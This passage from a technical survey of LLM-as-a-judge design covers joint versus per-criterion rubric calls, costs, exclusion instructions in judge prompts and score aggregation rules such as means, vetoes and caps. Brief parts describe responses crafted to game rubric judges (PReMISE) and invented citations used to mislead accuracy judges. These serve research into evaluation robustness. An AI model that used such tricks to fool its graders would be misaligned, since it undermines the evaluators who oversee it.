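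Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested more recent models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The paper is mainly about a cheaper kind of classifier, but an appendix compares the two ways of calling an ordinary LLM judge. In one run, the judge received a single criterion per call. In the other, it received the whole rubric and still returned a verdict and an explanation for every criterion. Both runs used the same wording for the criteria. The judges graded 1,021 texts from nine sets, which included chemistry exam answers, health advice, learners' essays and chatbot dialogues. This required 5,003 verdicts, each on one criterion for one text.

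Three judges and nine sets gave 27 comparisons. The joint call was more accurate in 13, the separate calls in 11, and 3 were tied. The researchers classed 16 differences as parity, meaning that the 90% interval lay within 5 points of zero. Only four differences had a 95% interval that excluded zero, some favoring the joint call and others the separate calls.

Two of the four changes were gains for joint calls on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 20.0% and Gemini's from 29.8% to 35.9%. Only these two gains stayed significant after the researchers corrected the p-values for the number of comparisons. The other two changes were losses for joint calls, 5.3 points for Luna on answers to questions from Reddit and 4.5 points for Gemini on the replies in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 is a weak test, because always giving the same rating would have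 scored 60.0%, more than Gemini reached with either kind of call.

ELLIPSE makes up almost a third of the verdicts and strongly affects the overall result. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the judge graded the whole rubric in one call.

| Judge | All nine sets | Without ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 | +1.2 |

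The gain on ELLIPSE does not show that joint calls distinguish the qualities of an essay better, because part of it probably comes from greater leniency. Luna graded the essays far too harshly, on average 1.28 levels below the human raters with separate calls and 1.05 levels below with joint calls. With joint calls, its accuracy also rose from 7.8% to 19.4% on phraseology but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

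The criteria for the chemistry answers and health advice are closer to the checks a veto might use, because each is either met or not. Here the six differences ranged from −0.9 to +2.2 points, and all counted as parity. The researchers still kept separate calls as their main method, citing the halo effect. They also developed *Autorubric*, which makes separate calls by default for the same reason. Their results give little evidence that this default makes current judges more accurate overall.

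### Comparisons that favour separate calls

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest advantage for separate calls. The study used InfoBench, a dataset that breaks each instruction into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response has the requested format. Experts had answered these questions for five responses to each of 50 instructions and scored each response overall from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B did the same. The researchers measured agreement between the experts and the models by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how often two raters put a pair of items in the same order.

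| What the judge was asked | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| All yes-or-no questions in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Each question in a separate call | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |

Separate calls nearly tripled both judges' agreement with the experts. In joint calls, the judges' answers leaned heavily towards "yes", while in separate calls the mix of answers was closer to the experts'. The judges seem to have overlooked failures when they had a list of questions to answer. Even with separate calls, neither judge agreed with the experts as much as it did when giving one overall score, but comparing overall scores with overall scores is a different task.

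The essay results were closer. Huynh and colleagues used school essays scored by trained human raters and tested each judge on 13 combinations of essay topic and quality. For Llama, separate calls were significantly better in 11 of the 13 and joint calls in none. For GPT-4o, separate calls were significantly better in 6 and joint calls in 4. Most differences were small. For example, when GPT-4o graded the organisation of essays on one topic, its tau was 0.497 with separate calls and 0.448 with a joint call.

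On two of the three topics, GPT-4o's joint call did better on content, which came first in the list, and worse on language, which came third. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not vary the order, and on the remaining topic the joint call did better on the last quality. Both judges are also much older than the ones Rao and Callison-Burch tested.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, also found that separate calls worked better. Two judges, the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each criterion of a rubric. The researchers treated the majority verdict of three stronger models as correct. Judging the criteria together in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. Repeated joint calls also agreed with each other less often than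 repeated separate calls in seven of the eight.

The small judge became more lenient in joint calls. It marked more criteria as met, both correctly and incorrectly. This shift was larger for criteria in the early and middle parts of the rubric than for those near the end. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Because the small judge passed so many criteria, it also gave different answers the same total more often. In one setting with science questions, the share of tied answer pairs rose from 26.3% to 63.6%.

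These judges wrote a reason before every verdict, as in the PRIMEAPE condition where separate calls lost 3 points. The opposite result may come from the kind of criterion. Zhang and colleagues had judges decide whether one answer met a specific requirement, while the PRIMEAPE judges decided which of two answers was better on a broad quality. A narrow requirement leaves a judge less room to write about irrelevant differences. The labels also differ. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with stronger models instead of people, which would not reveal any biases those models shared with the judges.

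The best arrangement may depend on the task. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which studied automated grading of students' answers in economics and medicine, found that no single configuration was best everywhere. It suggests larger models and added training material for economics, and "criterion-wise chaining" for medicine. It also recommends checking a judge against human ratings for each task and each criterion before use.

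### General agreement and the detection of faults

Most of these results measure general agreement, which can hide the errors that matter for a veto. In the earlier example of 100 support replies, 10 of which disclose private data, suppose a joint call flags 6 replies, 5 of them correctly, and a separate privacy judge flags 16, 7 of them correctly.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
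| Joint call | 94% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Separate privacy judge | 88% | 0.44 | 0.70 |

The joint call has better accuracy and precision, but the separate judge finds two more disclosures.

The figures from PRIMEAPE, Rao and Callison-Burch, Huynh and colleagues, and T-Tech are all of this general kind. PRIMEAPE's safety criterion comes closest to a safety check, but it compares two responses on which is less harmful, so two harmful responses could tie. Huynh and colleagues observed a leaning towards "yes", which suggests that joint calls miss faults, though the researchers give no recall or precision for them.

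Only Zhang and colleagues report missed faults and false alarms separately. Their true negative rate is the share of failures that the judge caught. Their true positive rate is the share of satisfactory answers that it passed, and the rest are false alarms. For the small judge, separate calls seem better at finding faults than joint calls, which caught a smaller share of them but also raised fewer false alarms. None of the comparisons reports whether separate calls raise the precision of a judge's flags, which also depends on how common faults are.

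Whether a judge gives its reason before or after its verdict also affects the balance between missed faults and false alarms. Zhang and colleagues found that judges were most accurate in five of eight settings when they gave the verdict first. But these judges missed more faults and raised fewer false alarms than judges that reasoned first. A developer who wants a strict privacy judge might therefore ask for the reason first and accept somewhat lower accuracy.

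### Calls, cost and delay

If *N* models grade each of *M* criteria separately, as when *Autorubric* uses a jury for every criterion, each answer takes *N* × *M* calls. Three models and four criteria take 12 calls, compared with three if each model grades all the criteria at once.

The cost rises much more slowly than the number of calls. Rao and Callison-Burch recorded both for the same 5,003 verdicts.

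| | Separate calls | Joint calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per judge | 5,003 | 1,021 | 4.90 |
| Cost, GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 1.82 |
| Cost, Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 1.79 |
| Cost, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 1.23 |

Most of the cost comes from the text the judge generates, including its hidden reasoning, and a joint call still has to generate a verdict and an explanation for every criterion. Joint calls did reduce the reasoning per criterion, by about half for Luna and about a third for the other two judges. The cost gap grows with the number of criteria. For Gemini, separate calls cost 1.33 times as much as joint calls on health advice, which had about two criteria per text, and 2.47 times as much on whole dialogues, which had ten.

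Prompt caching also reduces the difference in cost. Providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if they have recently processed the same opening. Without this discount, Luna's separate calls would have cost 2.36 times as much as its joint calls. Each request gave the criterion before the text to be graded, so the cache covered only the fixed instructions, and the provider charged full price for nearly every rereading of the text. Putting the text first and the criterion last would probably save more, because all the calls about one reply would then share a longer opening.

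Joint calls can lose their price advantage if the developer corrects for the order of the criteria, a correction that isn't needed when each call grades only one criterion. Xu and colleagues averaged over several orders, which took twice as many calls as grading each criterion separately would have, and each of their calls graded every criterion.

The effect on delay is harder to establish. Separate calls can run at the same time, so the wait for one reply depends on the slowest call, if the provider accepts that many requests at once. Rao and Callison-Burch recorded total times, but their runs aren't directly comparable. Gemini took 950 seconds with separate calls and 1,288 with joint calls, but on most of the sets it handled 20 requests at a time in the first run and only 8 in the second. Developers who grade stored outputs can also pay less if they accept slower results. *Agreement Without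 Alignment* used providers' discounted batch services for 129,770 requests. The main evaluation cost $236.69, and collecting all the results took almost 24 hours.

A failed separate call loses one verdict, while a failed joint call can lose all the verdicts on a text. With DeepSeek, nine separate calls failed, losing nine verdicts, and five joint calls failed, losing 24. If a privacy verdict can veto a reply, the developer needs a rule for replies where that verdict is missing.

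Separate judges also need the same facts. If the accuracy judge has the current refund policy and the completeness judge has last year's, they may disagree even though both reason correctly. The system in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* avoids this by drawing all evidence from one shared store that numbers each version of the information.

A developer can judge some qualities separately and grade the rest together. The support company could grade privacy in one call, because missing a disclosure is serious, and accuracy, completeness and tone in another. That would take two calls per reply instead of four, and the scores for the other three qualities could not anchor the privacy score. None of these studies tested such a mixture.

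## Instructions that keep each judge to its own quality

A judge scoring privacy in a separate call still reads the whole answer, so a friendly tone or a wrong date can affect its score. Developers can add negative constraints, which tell a judge what not to assess, such as "Ignore grammar" in *Specialists or Generalists?*. These instructions are meant to keep several judges from deducting points for the same mistake and to keep good style from raising an accuracy score.

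### One mistake, several deductions

Suppose a support reply would score 9 on all four dimensions if it didn't give the wrong refund period. The accuracy judge gives it a 4, so the average is 7.75 instead of 9. If the completeness judge also takes off five points because the correct period is missing, the average drops to 6.5. The mistake then lowers the average by twice as much, though the developer never chose to give it double weight.

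*PRBench* forbade criteria that repeat one another for this reason, and the guidelines for rubric writers in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) also forbid penalising the same error more than once. The rule is harder to apply across specialist judges because each one is given only its own prompt, so the developer has to decide in advance which judge handles which fault. *LegalScope* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, does this for missing citations. An answer that cites no legal authority gets 0 for citation relevance but can still earn limited credit on the other two dimensions. An earlier, stricter version of the rubric had penalised ordinary omissions too heavily.

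One mistake can also lead to another. *SoK* (2026), a paper on automated grading of legal answers, proposes judging follow-on errors against the candidate's earlier decision. If a reply gives a return period of 14 days instead of 30, then calculates the deadline correctly from 14 days, it would lose points only for the wrong period.

Some overlap may be deliberate. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), models write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles, and the method removes only exact duplicates. It keeps similar criteria because a requirement that several roles raise independently may be important. With a fixed set of specialists, though, a developer can give an important dimension more weight, which is easier to see and adjust than an accidental overlap.

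### Style that raises an accuracy score

LLM judges can have strong preferences about style. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (headings, lists and bold text) and one in plain prose, so the correct verdict was a tie. Soumik's bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Better readability does not seem to explain the preference. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time.

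Soumik's judges compared the answers as a whole, so their preference does not show that style affects a score for accuracy alone. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by asking three newer judges only which answer was correct. For one test, a language model added invented citations to the wrong answers and made the right ones sound casual. Gemma 4 26B then chose the right answer in only 51.0% of 500 pairs, close to chance, and even Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 78.8%. On questions from the same dataset where the wrong answers had confident wording instead, all three judges were right at least 92% of the time. Polished formatting on wrong answers to maths problems also misled them fairly rarely. Fake evidence therefore seems more likely than polished formatting to mislead an accuracy judge.

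### A prompt for the privacy judge

The privacy judge of the support company could have this prompt:

> Grade a customer-support reply on privacy only. You will receive the customer's message, the customer's own record and the reply. Assess whether the reply reveals personal data about anyone else, or more of this customer's data than the answer needs. Personal data include names, addresses, orders and payment details. Treat an address or order number that does not match the customer's record as another person's data, even if it may be a typing error. Base the score only on the data that the reply reveals, not on whether the reply is correct, complete or polite. For example, do not lower the score for a wrong refund period or a rude phrase, and do not raise it for a friendly tone. First quote the passage that supports your finding, if there is one. Then give a score from 0 to 10: 10 if the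 reply reveals nothing it should not, 3 to 9 if it reveals too much of this customer's own data, and 0 to 2 if it reveals another person's. Finally, list any serious problem outside privacy under "other concerns", without changing the score.

The positive definition matters most, because no list of exclusions can anticipate every requirement a judge might add. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a required software filter because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary mitigation. DeepSeek V4 Pro approved English output because it matched the language of the user's prompt, although the criterion required Chinese.

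The rule about mismatched addresses settles which judge handles a case that could fall under either accuracy or privacy, and which way that judge should err. *GUARD* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make reasoning models forget particular facts, used a similar rule for its leak judge, which had to report a leak if it was unclear whether a text revealed a protected fact. Such a rule should raise recall but also produce more false alarms.

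### How well judges obey exclusions

No published experiment seems to have removed the exclusions from a set of specialist judges and measured the change. The evidence for using exclusions is indirect and comes mainly from tests of single judges and research on negation.

Yin and colleagues again provide the closest test. In their standard prompt, they already asked the judge to focus on correctness and avoid bias. In a longer version, they described one specific bias and added exclusions, such as telling the judge not to penalise an answer for lacking citations. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer with the standard prompt and with the longer one.

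| Misleading feature | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 78.8% → 90.6% | 71.2% → 82.8% | 51.0% → 74.8% |
| Confident wording | 99.0% → 99.0% | 92.4% → 96.0% | 92.8% → 96.4% |
| Positive tone | 86.4% → 90.8% | 86.2% → 86.0% | 78.9% → 81.2% |
| Greater length | 94.0% → 95.2% | 95.0% → 94.4% | 76.4% → 75.4% |
| Polished formatting | 97.6% → 96.8% | 95.2% → 94.6% | 91.2% → 90.8% |

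The longer prompt helped greatly with invented citations but hardly at all with length or formatting. High initial accuracy partly explains this, but Gemma had plenty of room to improve on length and got slightly worse. Having Gemma check its verdict for length bias and then decide again worked better, raising its accuracy from 76.4% to 91.6%.

Even the gain on citations is imperfect evidence that exclusions help. The longer prompt also warned that citations might be fake, which may have helped the judges by itself, and the study did not test the warning and the exclusions separately. Its judges also chose between answers, whereas a specialist scores one answer on a scale.

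*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) includes "do-not-reward" clauses among several kinds of edit for improving a rubric. One of its examples is close to the support company's problem: under a vague rubric, a judge may reward a well-written reply that promises customers 60 days to return electronics, although the policy allows only 30. To test the rubrics, the researchers had a model write responses designed to score well while violating the purpose of a criterion. The edits reduced the success rate of these attacks from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement among the judges barely changed. This result covers all the kinds of edit together, so it doesn't show how much the do-not-reward clauses contributed. The researchers also limited each revised criterion to at most 150 words and two clauses against such exploits, which is a sensible way to stop prompts from growing with every newly discovered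 mistake.

Research on negation gives some reason to doubt that a judge will obey an instruction to leave something out. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) also describes negation as still difficult, and cites work in which affirmative paraphrases improved performance. This is why the privacy prompt specifies what to base the score on as well as what to leave out.

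Newer models still break explicit bans, though not always by accident. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) examined failures to write text without a particular letter. Of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 288 failures, 235 were slips. GPT-5.5 failed 58 times, but in 50 of those cases it used the forbidden letter while explaining that the task was infeasible.

The small judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Qwen2.5-7B, had a more general weakness than trouble with negation. It often failed to follow reversed criteria, but it also did poorly when the criterion stayed the same and the response changed. Given one response written to satisfy a criterion and another written to violate it, the judge reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

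### Whether naming a quality draws attention to it

An instruction to ignore grammar might draw a judge's attention to grammar, just as people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) found that language models became more likely to output a word after being told not to mention it. The effect was strongest when related text came between the instruction and the output, and in a judge's prompt, the answer being evaluated could be such text. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found that negative constraints can fail even when the model partly suppresses the forbidden word, a sign that it has interpreted the instruction correctly.

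*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found a weaker effect inside the models. The researchers measured how well they could recover a concept from a model's internal activity. Recovery was best when the prompt simply mentioned the concept, somewhat worse when the prompt asked the model to suppress it, and far worse when the prompt left it out. Telling a model to exclude a concept may therefore keep it active, but no more prominent than simply mentioning it would.

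This evidence doesn't show that exclusions distort scores, because a judge can mention grammar in its reasoning and still leave it out of the score. Omitting grammar from the prompt doesn't guarantee that the judge will ignore it either. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 overreacted to bad grammar even when the prompt contained no criterion. A reasonable compromise is to exclude only the few qualities most likely to interfere, then test the judge on answers that differ only in those qualities.

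### Withholding other criteria and material

A developer can also leave distracting material out of the prompt instead of telling the judge to ignore it. *LegalScope* withholds from the judge the name of the model that wrote the answer, the scores for other dimensions and any earlier review notes.

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of withholding more information from judges. Their benchmark asks models to write documents in which each requirement applies to one section. People labelled 305 requirement-passage pairs and found violations in 78. Judges then assessed the same requirements in two setups. One gave them the full request, with all its requirements, and the whole document. The other gave them only a short description of the task, one requirement and the passage it applied to.

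| Judge | Material | Violations caught (of 78) | Valid passages rejected (of 227) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Everything | 10 | 3 | 0.541 |
| Gemma 4 31B | One requirement and its passage | 33 | 6 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Everything | 4 | 22 | 0.444 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | One requirement and its passage | 49 | 96 | 0.558 |

When the judges saw all the material, both accepted nearly every passage. Withholding material more than tripled the violations Gemma caught and added only three false alarms. Qwen also caught many more, but it wrongly rejected 42% of the valid passages, which would make it a poor choice for a veto.

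The experiment removed the other requirements and the rest of the document at the same time, so its results don't show how much each change mattered. The researchers think the judges mostly failed to find the relevant passage in a long text. If so, the gain would be smaller for a short support reply, where privacy and tone concern the whole text. The human annotators were also given only the passage, which may have favoured judges that were given the same text.

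*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used separate judges for task completion and privacy, and limited what the privacy judge saw. The paper studied AI agents that combine harmless details from several tools into a sensitive conclusion about someone. The completion judge received the user's request, the t results from the tools and the agent's final answer, and decided only whether the answer completed the task, without assessing privacy. The leakage judge received only the sensitive conclusion and the final answer, and decided whether the answer stated or clearly implied the conclusion. It could not excuse a leak on the ground that the answer was useful, because it never saw the request. A second model reviewed both judges' decisions. On a 30% sample, human reviewers agreed with 90.3% of the completion and leakage decisions.

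In GUARD, Yan and colleagues split the judging into two stages so that the evaluator would not struggle with "conflicting evaluation objectives". A model that has successfully forgotten a fact should neither reveal it nor produce nonsense in its place. The leak judge saw the protected answer and checked the model's reasoning and final reply separately for leaks. The quality judge did not see the answer and was told not to work it out. It graded whether the reasoning was natural and free of invented facts. Blind human annotators agreed with 46 of 50 leak decisions and all 100 pass-or-fail decisions on quality.

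The split was incomplete because the quality judge also had to penalise "protected facts", although it lacked the text that would identify them. Averaging the two judges' scores could therefore count one leak twice. The researchers did not average them. They used the leak judge to choose a version of the model during training and the quality judge to evaluate outputs afterwards.

The verdicts of other judges may be the most important thing to withhold. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model grade the work of coding agents that wrote tests for software bugs. They evaluated its scores using AUC, here the probability that an attempt whose test really detected the bug scores higher than one whose test did not. AUC was 0.728 when the judge saw only the agent's work, and rose by 0.103 when it also saw how the test had run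 on the faulty code. Showing the judge the correct repair, or hiding the raw output of the agent's tools, made no clear difference. The test result was useful information, so the higher AUC does not mean that the judge got better at assessing the work itself. A privacy judge that learned of a low accuracy score might be swayed in the same way, but the study did not test that.

Withholding too much information from a judge makes it useless. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) calls a judge "blind" if it has the answer and a list of possible faults but lacks the facts that the answer must respect. Qiao and colleagues' leakage judge needed only two texts because the researchers had written the sensitive conclusion in advance. The support company has no such text for each new reply, so its privacy judge needs the customer's record to tell whether an address belongs to the customer or to a stranger.

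### Restricting the output

A fixed output format is the easiest limit to enforce, because a program can reject any output that doesn't match. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that uses five LLM judges, requires each judge to fill in a set structure, which prevents unreadable verdicts. Qiao and colleagues' judges returned a yes-or-no label, a confidence level and a short reason.

But a format controls only what the judge can report. A privacy judge that may return only an integer can still lower the score because of a rude phrase, and the developer would have no sign of the error. Asking for evidence makes such errors easier to find. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of AI systems that support caregivers, gives its judges a separate prompt for each dimension and requires them to extract evidence. If the privacy judge quotes a rude sentence that contains no personal data, a reviewer can see that it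 considered something other than privacy.

A program can also check that the quoted words appear in the answer. *SoK* treats a failed check as an error in the grading system and never as a reason to deduct points. The check catches invented quotations, but it cannot show that a real quotation supports the score.

### Faults that no judge covers

When each judge scores only its own quality, a fault that falls outside all of those qualities can go unscored. A support reply that recommends a competitor's product may be accurate, complete, polite and respectful of privacy, yet the company would not want to send it. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in grading code, where a judge that assesses every written criterion correctly still misses violations of a requirement the rubric omits. A more capable judge does not help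 if it follows the same rubric.

Other faults appear only when a judge considers two qualities together. A cheerful, accurate reply about closing an account is usually good, but the cheerfulness is offensive if the account belonged to a customer who has just died. The tone judge will miss this if its prompt tells it to ignore the content. It needs a narrower instruction, such as "Use the content to decide which tone is suitable, but do not grade whether the content is correct."

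Dividing the answer itself creates a similar gap. In the cases that Qiao and colleagues studied, each detail was harmless on its own and only the combination was sensitive. A privacy judge that received one passage at a time, as in LIFT, could approve every passage even if together they revealed a secret.

One remedy is to add a judge that receives the definitions of the other judges' dimensions and reports only serious problems that none of them covers. A judge with such an open task can easily invent requirements, so a person should probably review its findings before they affect the score.

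An easier remedy is the unscored "other concerns" field in the privacy prompt, where the judge can report a false statement without lowering the privacy score. The field should come after the score, so that listing unrelated faults cannot influence the score. There seems to be no published test of either remedy, but the field takes little effort to try. If the same concern keeps appearing, the developer can write a criterion for it and assign that criterion to one judge.

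## The arithmetic of averages, vetoes and caps

A formula combines the judges' scores into one result. The choice of formula can determine which of two answers wins, even when every score is correct. Errors in the scores are a separate problem, and they affect some formulas more than others.

### Seven rules applied to two replies

Let x₁ to xₙ be the scores from n judges, where higher is better, and let w₁ to wₙ be weights that add to 1. The support company's Reply A scored 9 for accuracy, 1 for privacy, 9 for completeness and 9 for tone. Reply B scored 6, 7, 6 and 7 on the same criteria. In the table, x̄ is the plain mean, and a reply "fails" if its privacy score is 2 or less, which under the company's prompt means it reveals another person's data.

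| Rule | Formula | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | x̄ = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Weighted mean (privacy 0.4, others 0.2 each) | w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Minimum | min(x₁, …, xₙ) | 1 | 6 |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Veto | g × x̄, where g is 0 if the reply fails and 1 otherwise | 0 | 6.5 |
| Cap of 3 | min(x̄, 3) if the reply fails, x̄ otherwise | 3 | 6.5 |
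| Penalty of 2 | x̄ − 2 if the reply fails, x̄ otherwise | 5.0 | 6.5 |

A scores higher than B only under the plain mean, although the result for the weighted mean depends on the weight given to privacy. If that weight is w and the other three dimensions share the rest equally, A scores 9 − 8w and B scores about 6.33 + 0.67w, so B wins when w exceeds about 0.31.

Published benchmarks use most of these rules. *LifeSearch* (2026), which evaluates research reports written by AI agents, takes a weighted mean of pass-or-fail criteria by dividing the total weight of the criteria a report meets by the total weight of all its criteria. *InvisibleBench* has a veto, so any "autofail" condition fails the system regardless of its other scores.

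*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) penalizes faults by giving some criteria negative weights. In its worked example, an answer earns 50 of 60 possible units for its merits and loses 30 for its faults, so its score is 100 × (50 − 30) / 60, or 33.3. Merits can still compensate for faults, since an answer with the same faults and full marks for everything else would score 50.

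A large enough penalty can rank replies as strictly as a veto. The highest possible mean for a reply that fails on privacy is 8, from a 2 and three 10s. The lowest possible mean for a reply that passes is 0.75, from a 3 and three 0s. Subtracting more than 7.25 from each failing reply's mean therefore puts it below every passing reply, while preserving the order among the failing ones. This works only if the developer allows negative totals, as the LLM Council's scoring does. Raising negative totals to zero would give many failing replies the same score.

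### When compensation is appropriate

The distinction between compensatory and non-compensatory methods is older than LLM judges. Compensatory methods accept trade-offs between criteria, while under non-compensatory methods, poor performance on any critical criterion limits the overall result. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) takes the distinction from multi-criteria decision theory, the study of choices between options that differ in several respects, and cites Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*.

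A weighted mean sets a fixed trade-off between qualities. Losing one point on dimension i lowers the mean as much as losing wᵢ / wⱼ points on dimension j. With equal weights, one extra point for tone makes up for one lost point for privacy. The trade-off is the same along the whole scale, so a fall in privacy from 10 to 9 lowers the mean as much as a fall from 3 to 2, although only the second means that the reply has exposed a stranger.

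Such a rate is reasonable when a customer would accept the exchange. A slightly curt reply that explains every step may well be as useful as a friendly one that leaves out a minor detail. The company can choose weights that reflect how much its customers care about each quality. An average also uses all the information in the scores, which helps when picking the best of several acceptable drafts.

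Letting high scores offset a low one makes much less sense when one person benefits and another is harmed. Reply A's accuracy and good tone help the customer who asked, but do nothing for the customer whose data the reply discloses. Offsetting is also inappropriate when a fault makes the other qualities worthless, as when a polite and complete answer describes the wrong product.

A veto gives one dimension absolute priority. Under a strict privacy veto, no improvement in accuracy could justify even the smallest privacy failure. Few companies would accept that if "failure" included repeating the customer's own first name. A veto therefore needs a narrow definition of failure, such as revealing another person's data, with lesser faults scored in the ordinary way.

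The developer also has to decide whether the dimension with the veto should still count in the average. A reply that avoids the question might get 5 for accuracy, 10 for privacy, 0 for completeness and 8 for tone. Its mean is 5.75 with privacy and 4.33 without it. Using privacy only as a veto prevents an unhelpful reply from raising its average just by revealing no private information.

### When a weight can act as a veto

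A developer might hope to get the effect of a veto by giving an important dimension a large weight. Whether this works depends on the pass mark. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and an output passes if its weighted mean is at least T. An output with 0 on dimension i does best if it gets 1 on everything else, which gives it a total of 1 − wᵢ. A zero on that dimension therefore always fails the output only if

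1 − wᵢ < T, or equivalently wᵢ > 1 − T.

With a pass mark of 0.6 and scores from 0 to 1, a judge's zero guarantees a failing average only if that judge's weight exceeds 0.4. At most two judges can have that much weight, because the weights sum to 1 and three such judges would need more than 1.2. Two would leave less than 0.2 for all the other judges together.

With equal weights, each of n judges has a weight of 1 / n, so the pass mark must exceed 1 − 1 / n. That threshold is 0.75 for four judges and 0.95 for a rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria. With a pass mark above 0.95, failing any one of those 20 criteria is enough to reject an output.

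The condition is stricter if the company wants to reject outputs with low scores as well as zeros. If a score of f or less counts as a failure, an output that fails judge i can still total as much as 1 − wᵢ(1 − f), so that judge's weight must exceed (1 − T) / (1 − f). The support company treats 2 out of 10 as a privacy failure, so f is 0.2. At a pass mark of 0.6, the privacy judge needs a weight above 0.5, which only one judge can have because the weights sum to 1.

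Such a weight also lets a high privacy score make up for low scores elsewhere. With a weight of 0.5 on privacy, a reply that gets 10 for privacy reaches the pass mark of 6 with an average of only 2 for accuracy, completeness and tone. A separate veto avoids this because it can reject a reply but can't help one to pass.

### Means between the average and the minimum

Several of the rules belong to one family, the generalised means:

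M(p) = ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The lower p is, the more the result depends on the lowest scores. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1 / xᵢ. As p approaches −∞, the result approaches the minimum.

Fourati applied this family to published estimates of GPT-4's and GPT-5's abilities in ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and vision, on a scale where 100% is the ideal. The table shows the results beside those for the two support replies.

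| Mean | Reply A | Reply B | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 7.0 | 6.5 | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 5.2 | 6.5 | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0% | 0% |

Reply B's scores are close together, so its result hardly changes. GPT-5's result falls from 58% to 0% because it scored zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati considers the strict means too harsh and the arithmetic mean too generous, so the paper averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

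The 16% needs some caution because it depends on how Fourati handled zeros. The geometric mean of any set of scores that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with 10⁻⁶. With ten areas and one zero, the result is proportional to the tenth root of the replacement value. Using 0.01 instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 40%. A developer who uses a geometric mean for judges' scores has the same problem if the scale starts at 0, and can avoid it by starting the scale at 1.

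A geometric mean also does not guarantee that a reply with a serious failure will lose. A reply that reveals another person's data, scoring 2 for privacy and 10 for everything else, has a geometric mean of 6.7, which is higher than Reply B's 6.5. The harmonic mean would rank it below B, at 5.0. Neither mean has a threshold, so neither treats a score of 2 as different in kind from a score of 3.

When all the scores are fairly high, their geometric mean is almost the same as their arithmetic mean. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) tests how faithfully, impartially and cautiously three language models report the positions of political parties. The researchers varied the source material the models received and used the geometric mean across these conditions to penalise weaknesses confined to one of them. For the German election, the average score was 97% with clear evidence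 and within a point of that when the researchers added irrelevant passages or replaced the party's position with an opponent's. It was 86% with the evidence missing, 85% with vague evidence and 80% with contradictory evidence. The geometric and arithmetic means of these six scores differ by less than half a point.

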